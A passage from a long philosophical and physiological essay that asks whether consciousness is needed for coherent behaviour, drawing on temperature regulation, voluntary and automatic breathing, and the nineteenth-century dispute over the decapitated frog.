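The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed in 1971 that pleasure guides the control of body temperature. He warmed or cooled people in a bath and asked them to rate how pleasant it felt to put a hand in water at different temperatures. Cool water felt pleasant and warm water unpleasant when they were too hot, and the reverse when they were too cold. Cabanac called this change in pleasantness alliesthesia.

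If a stimulus feels good when it helps correct body temperature, a person can stay at a safe temperature by seeking comfort, without knowing their core temperature or why it matters. Yahiro and colleagues quote a definition from Cabanac and Serres in which temperature-regulating behaviour is an attempt "to avoid what humans call thermal discomfort or displeasure". Cabanac later argued that pleasure is a common currency, which lets an animal that is cold and hungry weigh warmth against food.

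This supports the target claim, because it gives conscious feeling a role in keeping an animal's goals from conflicting. Incentive learning may also support it. Balleine and Dickinson suggested in 1998 that consciousness is the interface between an animal's emotional reactions and its knowledge of what its actions do. On this view, a rat learns what heat is worth by feeling how pleasant it is. This is a hypothesis about how goal-directed action works, so it could be wrong, unlike the circular definition of "voluntary".

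Experiments with mice have found a partial parallel to alliesthesia. *Altered thermal preference by preoptic estrogen receptor alpha neurons in postpartum females* cites evidence that activating warm-sensitive preoptic neurons is rewarding only when the surroundings are cool enough that a mouse needs extra heat.

But "rewarding" describes what mice prefer, and a preference may not involve a feeling. *ThermoMaze behavioral paradigm for assessing immobility-related brain events in rodents* reports that mice explore a cold maze until they find a warm spot, where they spend most of their time and even fall asleep. The researchers take this as a sign that the mice are very comfortable. A mechanism that stopped the mice from exploring once their skin was warm could produce the same behaviour without any feeling, though they may well be comfortable.

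Cabanac's volunteers, unlike rats, could say how the water felt. Their ratings show that pleasure changes with what the body needs, but not that pleasure causes people to seek warmth or coolness. The brain could use one signal to produce both the feeling and the movement, much as cold skin can produce both a sensation and shivering through separate pathways.

Observers can also easily misjudge which feeling might guide an animal. Mice eat more in the cold, but Lal, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Xiphoid nucleus of the midline thalamus controls cold-induced food seeking*, found that the energy they have used drives their search for food more than the sensation of cold does. The cold mice switched between saving energy and looking for food. They may look for food because they feel hungry, but their behaviour alone does not establish that.

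### Lever pressing and the five questions

Pressing for heat restores a target temperature after a disturbance, within the limits of the lamp. The rats also adjust their pressing to how much heat each press delivers.

Rats can switch between inborn ways of reaching a comfortable temperature, and they can also learn new ones. In 1968, Epstein and Milestone reported that rats in the heat learned to give themselves cooling showers.

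Pressing a lever for heat can save a rat the energy it would use shivering, and does not normally work against keeping warm. The rats that shivered for hours beside a working lever wasted energy, but they undermined themselves only if they already knew what the lever did. A well-practised rat could also undermine itself by pressing out of habit after it had become too warm.

The food experiments show that rats can adjust a learned action to the value of its result, and Hendersen and Graham's experiment suggests that they can do so with heat. But this probably depends on how much the rat has practised, and after long training it may press the lever even when it no longer wants heat.

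Nobody knows whether the rat is aware of the warmth, of pressing the lever or of the connection between them. Pressing the lever is easier to call voluntary than the sleeper's shivering, but it is harder to show that the rat does it without awareness.

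## Breathing under automatic and voluntary control

A sleeper's sweating and a rat's lever pressing differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters for coherence. Breathing allows a cleaner comparison because the same muscle works under both automatic and voluntary control. The diaphragm, a sheet of muscle below the lungs, draws in air all night without the sleeper's attention. When she is awake, she can also use it to sing, sniff or hold her breath.

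### The brainstem rhythm and carbon dioxide

The rhythm of breathing comes from the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. According to *Multimodal Breathing Control*, experimenters knew nearly three centuries ago that animals went on breathing after losing the cerebral hemispheres but stopped after damage to the medulla. Breathing also continues under anaesthesia. In newborn rats, the brainstem and spinal cord can produce the rhythm even after removal from the body.

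A small group of cells in the medulla, the preBötzinger complex, drives inhalation. Nearby cells in the retrotrapezoid nucleus adjust the breathing rhythm to the body's needs. According to *Criteria for central respiratory chemoreceptors*, these cells respond to carbon dioxide and acid and send signals to the preBötzinger complex. Sensors in the arteries of the neck respond to both carbon dioxide and low oxygen.

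This is negative feedback, and a simple model shows how well it can work. Let P be the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, normally about 40 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and let V be the litres of fresh air that reach the depths of the lungs each minute. If the body produces carbon dioxide at a constant rate, doubling V halves P, so P × V is constant. Suppose that at rest P × V = 160, and that the brainstem sets breathing by the rule V = 2(P − 38). Both equations hold when P is 40 and V is 4.

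If the person goes for a walk and produces twice as much carbon dioxide, P × V becomes 320. Substituting the rule for V gives:

P² − 38P − 160 = 0

With these illustrative numbers, the solution is P ≈ 41.8 mmHg and V ≈ 7.6 litres. Breathing nearly doubles and carbon dioxide rises by less than 2 mmHg, and the walker need not notice either change. If V had stayed at 4 litres, P would have risen to 80 mmHg.

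### A separate route from the cortex

The nerve cells that make the diaphragm contract lie in the spinal cord. *The Supplementary Motor Area Exerts a Tonic Excitatory Influence on Corticospinal Projections* describes how they combine the brainstem rhythm with signals from the cortex and areas involved in emotion. The cortex may reach them directly. *Forebrain control of breathing* mentions experiments from the late 1950s in which stimulating the motor cortex of cats activated the nerve to the diaphragm after only a short delay. *Inspiratory resistances facilitate the diaphragm response to transcranial stimulation in humans* attributes speech and voluntary changes of breathing rhythm to such direct connections.

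Scalp electrodes can show when the cortex is involved in a movement by detecting the premotor potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. *The Relationship Between Respiratory-Related Premotor Potentials and Small Perturbations in Ventilation* reports that this potential occurs before a deliberate sniff, but that researchers do not detect it in healthy people breathing quietly. The brain therefore sends the same muscle different commands for a sniff and an ordinary breath.

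### When one route fails

In people with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome (CCHS), a rare genetic disorder, the automatic control of breathing is faulty. They breathe almost normally while awake but far too little during sleep, and depend on a ventilator at night from birth, according to *Normal sleep on mechanical ventilation in adult patients*. *Vocal cord collapse during phrenic nerve-paced respiration in congenital central hypoventilation syndrome* reports that without a ventilator, a sleeping infant's oxygen falls and carbon dioxide rises, but neither change increases breathing or wakes the child.

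The cortex seems to compensate during the day. *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing* reports on premotor potentials in seven adults with CCHS and eight healthy people. The patients had these potentials during quiet breathing, whereas the healthy people generally did not.

Consciousness may not be what keeps these patients alive, because waking up changes much in the brain besides awareness, and the cortex does many things that nobody is aware of. *The Cerebral Cost of Breathing*, a case study of one patient, examines whether cortical control of breathing can become automatic or run unconsciously. According to the summary in *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans*, the patient's executive functions, such as planning, improved when a ventilator took over. Breathing through the cortex therefore appears to compete with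 other mental work, but this does not show whether the patient notices each breath.

Locked-in syndrome can have the opposite effect. The patient is awake and aware but has lost almost all voluntary movement, usually through damage to the front of the brainstem. Neurologists have described locked-in patients who breathe regularly but cannot take a deep breath or hold their breath when asked. This fits the statement in *Brainstem dysfunction in critically ill patients* that injury can affect automatic and voluntary control separately. Other locked-in patients keep some voluntary control of their breathing. *Detection of response to command using voluntary control of breathing* (Charland-Verville, Lesenfants and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work in which people with the syndrome could use a communication device controlled by breathing.

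A locked-in patient, like someone with hiccups, may be fully aware of a movement that he cannot control. Trying to control breathing can even do harm. *Central nervous system control of breathing in natural conversation turn-taking* cites a patient with a degenerative brain disease whose voluntary efforts to control his breathing inhibited his automatic breathing.

### How a breath-hold ends

Healthy people can use the cortical route to hold their breath, but not for as long as they like. Parkes (2005), in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*, reviews what happens at the breakpoint, when the person breathes again. This breath is usually involuntary, and it normally comes well before the blood gases reach a level that would cause unconsciousness:

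| State | Oxygen (mmHg) | Carbon dioxide (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal breathing | About 100 | About 40 |
| Breakpoint after a full breath of air | About 62 | About 54 |
| Estimated loss of consciousness | Below 27 | 90 to 120 |

The breakpoint values are averages from only five people, and Parkes shows that they cannot be fixed thresholds at which the brainstem takes over, whether 62 mmHg for oxygen or 54 mmHg for carbon dioxide. People who breathe pure oxygen beforehand reach the breakpoint with oxygen still at about 550 mmHg, while people who start with too little oxygen can continue until it is between 24 and 43 mmHg. Carbon dioxide at the breakpoint also varies, from about 48 to 71 mmHg. People who have just reached the breakpoint can hold their breath again after inhaling a gas mixture that makes their blood gases worse, so the act of breathing seems to bring relief whether or not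 it improves blood gases.

Nobody has fully explained what causes the breakpoint in breath-holding. *Large Lung Volumes Delay the Onset of the Physiological Breaking Point* suggests that stretch sensors in full lungs postpone it, but Parkes reports that patients whose transplanted lungs had lost the nerve connections from these sensors held their breath about as long as other people. Paralysing the diaphragm lengthens breath-holds, so Parkes suspects that chemical sensors in the muscle contribute.

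During a breath-hold, a person suppresses the breathing movements, but the brainstem rhythm behind them apparently never stops. The heart normally speeds up and slows down in time with breathing, and Parkes points out in Physiology News that this variation persists from the start of the hold. *Respiratory system responses to a maximal apnoea* divides a maximal hold into an easy-going phase and a struggle phase of roughly equal length. Elite divers find the easy-going phase effortless.

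Even so, people can hold their breath for a purpose. *Safely prolonging single breath-holds to >5 min in patients with cancer* describes patients who practised breath-holding for radiotherapy, because the radiation is easier to aim when the chest is still. With medical preparation that included extra oxygen, they averaged about five and a half minutes. A patient who is sweating cannot choose to stop in order to help the treatment.

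### Air hunger

*Physiology of nitrogen* describes air hunger as the feeling people have when they perceive they are breathing less than they need to. Many physiologists once thought the feeling came from the breathing muscles, because people paralysed with curare had tolerated long pauses in breathing.

*Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) tested whether air hunger requires the breathing muscles to contract. The experimenters completely paralysed four volunteers without sedating them, and a ventilator breathed for them at a fixed rate and depth. The experimenters secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas, and the volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. At a median PCO2 of 35 mmHg, they felt little or no air hunger. At 44 mmHg, all four reported severe air hunger, as they had at nearly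 the same level before the paralysis. The feeling therefore does not require the breathing muscles to contract.

The discomfort of holding one's breath seems to require a working response to carbon dioxide. In *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993) studied five patients aged 8 to 17 with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome (CCHS). The patients reported no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could. According to Parkes, they held it almost twice as long as children of the same age and sex, and the experimenters had to tell four of the five to stop. But all three who exercised hard felt something like shortness of breath, and their breathing increased nearly as much as that of healthy children.

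Shea and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that signals from the chemical sensors may travel to the forebrain without passing through the breathing centres. Air hunger and automatic breathing would then be separate responses to the same signal, much like the feeling of cold and shivering, and exercise would have to cause breathlessness by another route. The second is that the brainstem may send the forebrain a copy of its own commands to breathe, so that breathlessness appears whenever those commands grow stronger, as they did in the exercising children. The feeling would then depend on the automatic response.

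### Morsella on conflicts over muscles

The reply is more convincing if there is a reason to expect consciousness to matter for voluntary behaviour but not for the control of glands and blood vessels. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues offer such a reason, passive frame theory, in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*.

Hunger, pain and learned plans can all prompt different movements of the skeletal muscles (the ones that move the body), but a hand can do only one thing at a time. Morsella and colleagues propose that consciousness lets these inclinations influence the muscles together, and that without it only one would control the movement. For example, someone carrying a hot dish feels both an urge to drop it and an urge not to, and someone underwater feels the same conflict about inhaling. Without consciousness, on this account, the person would drop the dish or inhale the water.

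On this theory, other conflicts don't need consciousness. Opposing influences on the pupil produce no inner struggle, and neither do conflicting sights and sounds. If a video shows a speaker mouthing "ga" while the sound is "ba", viewers hear "da". The theory is "passive" because consciousness provides the setting in which inclinations meet but does not choose between them. Bach's conductor is also supposed to settle conflicts among perceptions.

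Breath-holding fits the theory well. Quiet breathing involves no conflict and usually goes unnoticed, while holding one's breath against a growing drive to breathe is hard to ignore. The children with CCHS fit too, because they felt no conflict when the drive was missing. The paralysed volunteers fit less well, because they felt a strong urge to breathe but had no reason to resist it. Morsella and colleagues could answer that a single urge can also enter consciousness, where it can interact with any others that arise. That is reasonable, but it means that having a feeling is not evidence of a conflict.

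Not every combination of commands to a skeletal muscle seems to need consciousness. The spinal cord adds automatic and cortical signals together before the diaphragm contracts. *Inspiratory resistances facilitate the diaphragm response* reports that the diaphragm responds more strongly to magnetic stimulation of the cortex when a person is breathing in, and that researchers have found this effect during both sleep and waking. A defender of the theory could say that adding signals is easier than deciding between incompatible actions, but the theory would then need a way to tell which combinations are hard enough to require consciousness.

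Thirty commentaries appeared with the article, and some questioned this part of it. One cited evidence that people can inhibit an action unconsciously. In such experiments, participants prepare to press a button, and a stop signal shown too briefly for them to see consciously can still slow their response. If an unseen signal can oppose a prepared movement, two inclinations can affect the same muscle without both being conscious. The effects are small, though, and the participants are awake and have consciously learned what the signal means. Another commentary addressed whether consciousness has any function at all.

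### Solms on felt needs

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms and his co-author Panksepp argue in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012) that the most basic form of consciousness is affect, meaning feelings such as pleasure or distress, and that it arises in the upper brainstem. They trace a version of the idea to Sigmund Freud, who thought that consciousness monitors bodily needs, with unpleasure rising as a need builds up and pleasure following its release. They also hold that an animal can have a feeling without being able to recognise that it does.

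In later work, Solms argues that people feel a need when automatic correction no longer suffices and voluntary action must take over. A sleeper whose brainstem can keep carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg does not need to feel air hunger. If a pillow covers her face, breathing harder may not be enough, and air hunger that wakes her gives her a chance to push the pillow away. This argument gives the reply a principled basis by explaining why the same need can be unconscious at one moment and conscious the next. It also extends Cabanac's idea that thermal pleasure guides behaviour.

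The experiment by Banzett and colleagues supports it. Because the ventilator delivered a fixed amount of air, the volunteers' brainstems could not correct the rise in carbon dioxide, and the volunteers felt severe air hunger. *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996) describes a related hypothesis, that awake people control their breathing partly to limit this feeling.

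But a need can become urgent without anyone feeling it. The children with CCHS needed to breathe as much as anyone else when they held their breath. Pilots can become confused from lack of oxygen at high altitude without feeling short of breath, because they are still breathing out carbon dioxide. Dangerously high blood pressure usually causes no feeling either. Solms could reply that feelings evolved only for needs that the brain can detect and that a quick action could meet. That claim is more accurate but weaker, since it no longer predicts a feeling whenever automatic control fails.

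As with thermal pleasure, the timing of air hunger does not show that the feeling itself produces the rescue.

### Pierson and Trout on volition

In *What is Consciousness For?*, Pierson and Trout (2005) propose that the ultimate function of consciousness is to make volitional movement possible, and that all other conscious processes serve this function. In their view, the direct act of will is an effort of attention. A brain left to itself would follow its automatic tendencies, but conscious effort can override them by keeping attention on something else for longer.

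They mean that a volitional act is neither random nor determined by earlier events, and that consciousness acts on the brain instead of merely arising from it. They argue that people experience themselves as making choices, so anyone who calls this an illusion has the burden of proof. They also argue that determinists cannot claim to know that determinism is true, because on their own view they would believe it anyway. This second argument fails. A calculator's circuits determine that it will display 4 for 2 + 2, and 4 is still the right answer.

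Breath-holding appears to be a case of the will overriding an automatic process, but the evidence does not clearly show that this depends on an effort of attention. Parkes reports that distractions such as mental arithmetic or squeezing a ball lengthen breath-holds by 13 to 19 per cent. If breath-holding depended on constant conscious effort, distraction might be expected to shorten it. Pierson and Trout could reply that distraction draws attention away from the discomfort and so reduces the effort required. Either way, these experiments do not show that the decision to hold or release the breath has no ordinary causes.

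Pierson and Trout also ask why natural selection would "torture conscious organisms with pain" if those organisms could avoid harm only automatically. The same question applies to air hunger. This is a good reason to suspect that unpleasant feelings do something, but the useful effect could still come from the underlying brain activity. If Pierson and Trout are right about the general function of consciousness, the reply gains support, as long as the definition of "voluntary" doesn't already assume their view.

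### Whether control is a sign of experience

Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, separates two doubts that apply to all these theories. The first is that an activity people perform consciously might be possible without consciousness. The second is that consciousness might contribute nothing even to an activity that cannot occur without it. For example, the brain activity needed to hold one's breath might inevitably produce awareness, just as a pumping heart inevitably makes a thudding noise. Seth thinks both doubts are probably mistaken in general but hard to rule out.

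In 2009, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy raised the related worry that researchers who use voluntary control as the mark of consciousness may discover how the brain produces voluntary control but learn little about how it produces experience. Breathing provides examples of experience without such control. A locked-in patient may have experiences but be unable to control his breath, and the paralysed volunteers suffered from air hunger when they could not move at all.

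Voluntary control of breathing can still be useful evidence of consciousness. Charland-Verville and colleagues tested whether a device that detects sniffing could reveal responses to commands in patients with severe brain injuries. A patient who sniffs whenever a doctor asks is probably conscious, but failing to sniff does not show that a patient is unconscious, because they may hear the request and be unable to carry it out.

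One answer to Hohwy is that experience and agency are connected more closely than cause and effect. Just as colour must cover some area, perhaps an experience must be at least a possible reason for someone to act. Air hunger would meet this condition even in a paralysed person, since it gives her a reason to breathe that she cannot act on. But this would show only that experience requires an agent, while the target claim also requires experience to make the agent's actions coherent.

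### Breathing and the five questions

| Question | Automatic breathing | Breath-holding |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restore a target after a disturbance? | Yes, it returns carbon dioxide to near its usual level | Partly: the person can keep the chest still against a growing drive to breathe |
| Can it use other means when one is blocked? | Only from a fixed set, such as breathing faster or more deeply | Yes, by closing the airway or by using muscles with the airway open |
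| Do its parts work against its end? | Rarely, but they can | The brainstem rhythm opposes it and finally ends it |
| Can the person withhold or change it? | The movement for a while, the rhythm not at all | Yes, until the breakpoint |
| Is there awareness, and of what? | Usually none, though people can notice the movement | Of holding, usually of the purpose, and often of air hunger |

At high altitude, automatic breathing can defeat its own purpose. Thin air makes a sleeping climber breathe harder, which removes so much carbon dioxide that the drive to breathe disappears. Breathing stops for several seconds, carbon dioxide builds up, and the cycle repeats. Blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the sensors, so each correction comes late and overshoots. Although no part of the system has broken down, this is a better example of unconscious regulation undermining itself than anything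 in ordinary temperature control.

Breath-holding can bring voluntary and automatic control of breathing into conflict in the same person. A radiotherapy patient who holds their breath to keep their chest still has to breathe at the breakpoint, which brings in air but moves the chest. For a swimmer trapped underwater, an involuntary breath would defeat both her aim of keeping water out and her body's aim of getting oxygen, so voluntary control protects her as long as it lasts.

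Whether an ordinary waking breath is voluntary depends on how strictly one applies the test. An office worker who has not noticed her breathing for an hour will hold her breath if somebody pays her to. But the offer makes her notice her breathing, and her earlier breaths did not depend on anything she wanted. It is more accurate to call those breaths involuntary but open to interruption, so they are not the example of voluntary behaviour without awareness that the objector needs.

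Breathing for speech is a better example for the objector. People tend to breathe in more deeply before a long sentence than before a short one, and they rarely notice. The size of the breath depends on what the speaker wants to say, and she would not take it if she decided to keep quiet, so it is voluntary under the definition used here. But she knows she is talking. A defender can accept that parts of a conscious action happen without awareness, and ask for a case in which the speaker is unaware of the whole conversation.

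## The headless frog and the nineteenth-century dispute over purpose

A defender of the target claim can still ask for an example of purposeful behaviour in an animal that is aware of nothing. In the nineteenth century, some physiologists thought that frogs without brains were such an example. Others who studied these frogs concluded that they were conscious.

### Pflüger's experiment

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported that a decapitated frog wipes acid off its skin and uses another leg if it cannot use the usual one. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the version that laboratory manuals later taught. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain but not its spinal cord, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the spot with one foot. The experimenter washes off the acid, waits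 five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog now usually wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

Physiologists such as Marshall Hall explained a reflex as a signal that travels from the skin to the spinal cord and back out to the muscles without involving the mind. This accounts for the first wipe. But if acid on the thigh only activated the muscles of one leg, a frog without that foot should keep waving the stump. Instead, the frog achieved the same end by different means, as Nagel's plasticity criterion requires.

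*Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870), by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, described an even more striking result. Huxley laid a headless frog on its back, drew one leg up at a right angle to the body, and put acid on the foot. The other leg slowly rose to match it until it could rub the acid away, even though a frog would rarely face this problem in the wild.

What a frog can do after such an operation depends on how much of the brain is left. Huxley and Klein between them give this picture:

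| What is left | What the frog still does | What it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipes off acid, changes legs, adapts to an unusual leg position | Breathe, or turn over when laid on its back |
| Spinal cord and medulla | Also breathes and turns over | Jump |
| Spinal cord, medulla and cerebellum | Also jumps when something irritates it | Move without a stimulus |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Also balances on a slowly turning hand and jumps round an obstacle | Feed itself, or move without a stimulus |

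Early reports often described a frog only as "decapitated", which makes them hard to compare. Klein mentions a frog that swam up into an upside-down jar, went back down, got out from under the rim and swam to the surface. He calls it an animal without a brain, but it had probably kept part of one, since by his own account a frog with only a spinal cord cannot breathe. Pflüger's result does not have this problem, since William Rutherford reported in 1871 that a frog still changes legs after a cut below the medulla.

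### Pflüger and Lewes on the feeling spinal cord

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness of its own. His main ally in Britain, the critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes, thought that "consciousness" was a confused term and argued for sensation and will instead:

1. Choosing between means to an end is a mark of sensation and will.
2. A frog with only a spinal cord chooses between means to an end.
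3. So the spinal cord probably has sensation and will.

A mark is a reliable sign, not a definition. Klein compares it to a card in a library catalogue, which usually means the book is on the shelf but doesn't guarantee it. The argument's conclusion therefore isn't true by definition, though it depends heavily on the first premise.

Huxley quotes Pflüger's claim that a kitten has two souls after an experimenter cuts through its spinal cord, because the front half cries and bites while the back half feels and moves just as voluntarily.

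Lewes also tried to show that his opponents faced a dilemma. He expected a headless frog to show any behaviour they picked as the sign of sensation and will. They would then have to credit the headless frog with both or admit that they had no evidence of either in a healthy frog.

Lewes illustrated this with a frog whose brain was intact but whose spinal cord he had cut halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled with its front legs and dragged its hind legs. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. An observer would normally say that the frog had lost voluntary control of its hind legs. Lewes replied that by the same reasoning it had lost control of its front legs too, and concluded that each half had a will of its own.

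The two halves are less alike than this suggests, because only the front half is still connected to a brain, and frogs that have lost their cerebral hemispheres never move unless something stimulates them. Lewes originally counted spontaneous movement as a sign of will, but he later dropped this criterion, arguing that a "spontaneous" act is merely one whose stimulus we cannot see. That may be true, but an animal that acts on inner stimuli such as hunger still differs from one that only responds to acid.

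### Lotze on habits left behind

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze objected that the frog had once had a brain. His argument was roughly this:

1. Intelligent action can train the nervous system until a complicated movement runs by itself.
2. The frog had a working brain until the operation.
3. So its wiping may be a mechanism left over from earlier intelligent action, with no intelligence or feeling behind it now.

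A frog cannot have practised for having its leg raised at a right angle, and Klein treats this case as a serious difficulty. But skills often extend to new cases. Someone who has only signed their name on paper can sign it in huge letters on a wall at the first attempt, using different muscles. A frog that had learned to bring one foot to the other might likewise manage it from a position it had never been in.

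Later research makes Lotze's first premise more plausible. According to *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function*, learning a movement changes the spinal cord as well as the brain. But in this model the brain has to maintain the spinal changes, so they might fade in an animal without a brain. The model is not about frogs, and the wiping circuits could equally be inborn.

If Lotze was right, a defender of the target claim could fall back on the weaker claim that consciousness is needed to acquire coherent behaviour but not to carry it out. This would also fit the well-practised rat that presses a lever out of habit, but not the sleeper's temperature control, since most of that is inborn.

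### Huxley on the frog as a machine

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, accepted that the frog's movements were purposive and denied that this was a sign of consciousness. He started from people with spinal injuries:

1. If an injury cuts through a man's spinal cord in the middle of the back, tickling his feet makes his legs draw up, but he feels nothing and cannot move them himself.
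2. What is true of a man's spinal cord is probably true of a frog's.
3. So a frog whose spinal cord is cut off from its brain probably wipes away acid without feeling it.
4. So purposive behaviour does not need consciousness.

This is close to the objection about the sleeper, with wiping in place of temperature control. Huxley compared the spinal cord to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when its owner presses a spring. A simple push sets off a complicated and useful sequence.

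The argument's weak point is its first premise, because the injured man can report only what reaches his brain. If his lower spinal cord had a separate consciousness, it would have no way of speaking. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute anyone who believed this, but he saw no reason to believe in something that could never show itself. Lewes answered that damage to the medulla stops breathing, yet nobody would call the medulla the only organ of breathing. In the same way, he argued, unconsciousness after brain damage does not show that consciousness belongs to the brain alone.

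Huxley was also more confident than his argument justified. In 1870 he called the question of whether a frog is conscious "totally insoluble". Four years later he claimed "most complete assurance" that the headless frog was not conscious, although the comparison with people made this only probable.

He then went much further and suggested that consciousness has no effect on behaviour even in healthy people. He compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without helping to drive it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. If it is true, consciousness causes no behaviour, so the target claim fails for healthy people as well as for frogs. But the frog gives little support for this view. Even if a frog can act without consciousness, consciousness may still affect what healthy people do, just as a pencil can help a child multiply even though a calculator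 doesn't need one.

### What experiment could decide

Klein separates two overlapping disputes. The first was about which movements survive which cuts to the nervous system, and experiments settled it fairly quickly. The second, about whether purposive movement is a sign of consciousness, remained open after fifty years of experiments.

The psychologist William James thought two opposing arguments about the headless frog could "eat each other up to all eternity". One could "level up" from the intact frog, reasoning that it is conscious when it acts intelligently, so a headless frog that acts intelligently is probably conscious too. Or one could "level down" from the spinal cord, reasoning that since the cord acts intelligently without consciousness, the brain may do the same. Both arguments rely on the similarity between the two frogs, so every new feat by a headless frog made both of them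 stronger.

The dispute about coherence could reach the same stalemate. A defender who treats coherent behaviour as proof of consciousness can answer any counterexample by attributing consciousness to it. On this view the headless frog is conscious, and perhaps the sleeper's hypothalamus is too. This protects the target claim in the same way as defining voluntary acts as conscious ones, and is just as uninformative. An objector who accepts no behavioural sign of consciousness has to rely on other evidence, such as what people report after an injury.

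According to the abstract of Klein's *The curious case of the decapitated frog* (2018), the dispute ended because one side's assumptions supported research that came to seem more fruitful. Physiologists who treated all movement as mechanical made rapid progress, and by 1900 most of them had stopped asking whether the spinal cord was conscious. Cannon wrote in a 1911 textbook that purposive movements need not be intended, and gave almost no argument beyond a version of Lotze's.

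In his lecture, Klein concludes that the two positions were conventions for doing research and therefore neither true nor false. This seems too strong, because the acid either hurts the frog or does not, even if nobody can find out. Huxley's comparison with people is also some evidence, though not proof, against a separate consciousness in the spinal cord, because the injured man could have reported pain and did not. The only comparable evidence for such a consciousness is the behaviour that both sides were trying to interpret.

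### How the spinal cord aims a leg

Modern experiments show how a spinal cord can produce some of this flexibility. *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* reports that when researchers electrically stimulate one small region of a frog's spinal cord, the leg pushes the foot towards the same place, wherever the foot starts. Only a few of the possible muscle combinations produce a stable pattern of forces like this.

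Two such patterns can add together. Suppose a foot can move along a straight line, and that one pattern pulls it towards point a and another towards point b, each with a force proportional to the distance. If c₁ and c₂ are the strengths of the two patterns, the total force on a foot at position x is:

F = −c₁(x − a) − c₂(x − b)

The force is zero, and the foot comes to rest, at:

x = (c₁a + c₂b)/(c₁ + c₂)

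If a is at 0 cm, b is at 10 cm and the second pattern is three times as strong as the first, the foot settles at 7.5 cm. A foot that starts at 3 cm moves forwards and one that starts at 12 cm moves back, although the spinal cord sends the same two commands in both cases. Part of the adjustment therefore comes from the mechanics of the leg, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side.

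The rest comes from feedback. Kargo and Giszter found that sums of these patterns can explain how a frog quickly corrects a wipe. *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses* reports that the spinal cord both plans and corrects the path of a wipe in this way. In 15 to 20 per cent of stimulation trials, the patterns did not add together, and one pattern completely dominated in all of those trials.

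This is awkward for Morsella and colleagues' theory that competing inclinations can influence the skeletal muscles together only through consciousness. Circuits in a frog's spinal cord can evidently blend two commands to a leg or carry out only one. Morsella and colleagues could answer that these are fragments of movement, not inclinations, but the frog can also choose between larger actions. *A Stochastic Dynamic Operator Framework That Improves the Precision of Analysis* (2024) reports that the same electrical stimulus to a frog's heel made it either wipe the heel with the other leg or pull the stimulated leg away.

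Combined force patterns are a better explanation of how one leg finds its target than of why the frog changes legs. The acid may keep irritating the skin until the signals spread to the circuits for the other leg. This is only a guess, though it would fit Huxley's remark that the second leg joins in "by and by". If it is right, the frog does not notice that one leg has failed and then choose the other. An observer would see the same behaviour either way, so the ability to switch to another means does not establish awareness.

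### The frog in slowly heated water

The physiologist Friedrich Goltz tested whether a brainless frog would protect itself from a different danger. *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold*, an encyclopedia entry, dates his "cooking test" to 1860. He slowly heated the frog in water, and it did not react.

In *Nature* in 1873, Lewes described a comparison between an intact frog and a brainless one in heated water. The intact frog grew restless when the water reached 25 °C, struggled harder as it got hotter and died at about 42 °C. The brainless frog sat still until the heat killed it, although it did wipe its skin when the experimenter applied acid.

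Lewes thought that the brainless frog had lost its sensitivity to temperature, which would let him keep his view that the spinal cord can feel. The physiologist Michael Foster, in *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* (1873), replied that this was wrong because a brainless frog pulls its leg out of slowly heated water if only its toes are in it. He pointed out that slow heating is a very weak stimulus and sulphuric acid a very strong one. If warming the whole body weakens every response, the frog will stop reacting to heat before it stops reacting to acid. Foster found that the response to acid also faded in the later stages of heating.

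Heinzmann (1872) reports in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen therm. Reize* that frogs heated slowly to 37 °C made no further reflex movements, even if he then raised the temperature much faster, and that they were completely rigid by 40 °C at the latest. A frog that sits still at 39 °C may therefore be unable to move. The informative range in Goltz's experiment is from 25 °C to about 37 °C, where an intact frog tries to escape and a brainless one does not. This contrast also depends on the speed of heating, since later writers credited Heinzmann with keeping even intact frogs still by warming them gradually enough.

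Even with these reservations, the brainless frog wipes a drop of acid from its thigh but stays in water that is about to kill it. Each wipe achieves its immediate end, but coherence across an animal's needs is much more demanding, because the animal has to deal with heat, hunger and injury without neglecting one for another. A frog without cerebral hemispheres fails similarly. It swallows food put in its mouth but starves if left to feed itself.

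Each frog's behaviour serves too few of the goals that a living frog has, although neither frog undermines itself. Wiping does not make the water hotter, and sitting still does not drive food away. Similarly, a shop is badly run if the staff polish the windows well while the stockroom floods, even though the polishing doesn't cause the flood. An objector therefore cannot use one well-aimed response to show that the whole animal behaves coherently.

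Removing the frog's brain also removes the preoptic area, most of the senses and whatever starts movement without an outside stimulus. Any of these losses could explain why the frog stays in the water, though a defender might attribute it to the loss of consciousness. The sleeper is a better test because her brain is whole and controls her breathing, blood pressure and temperature at once.

### The headless frog and the five questions

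The headless frog wipes irritants off its skin, correcting the path of its foot as it moves. It has no comparable way to restore its temperature when the water slowly warms.

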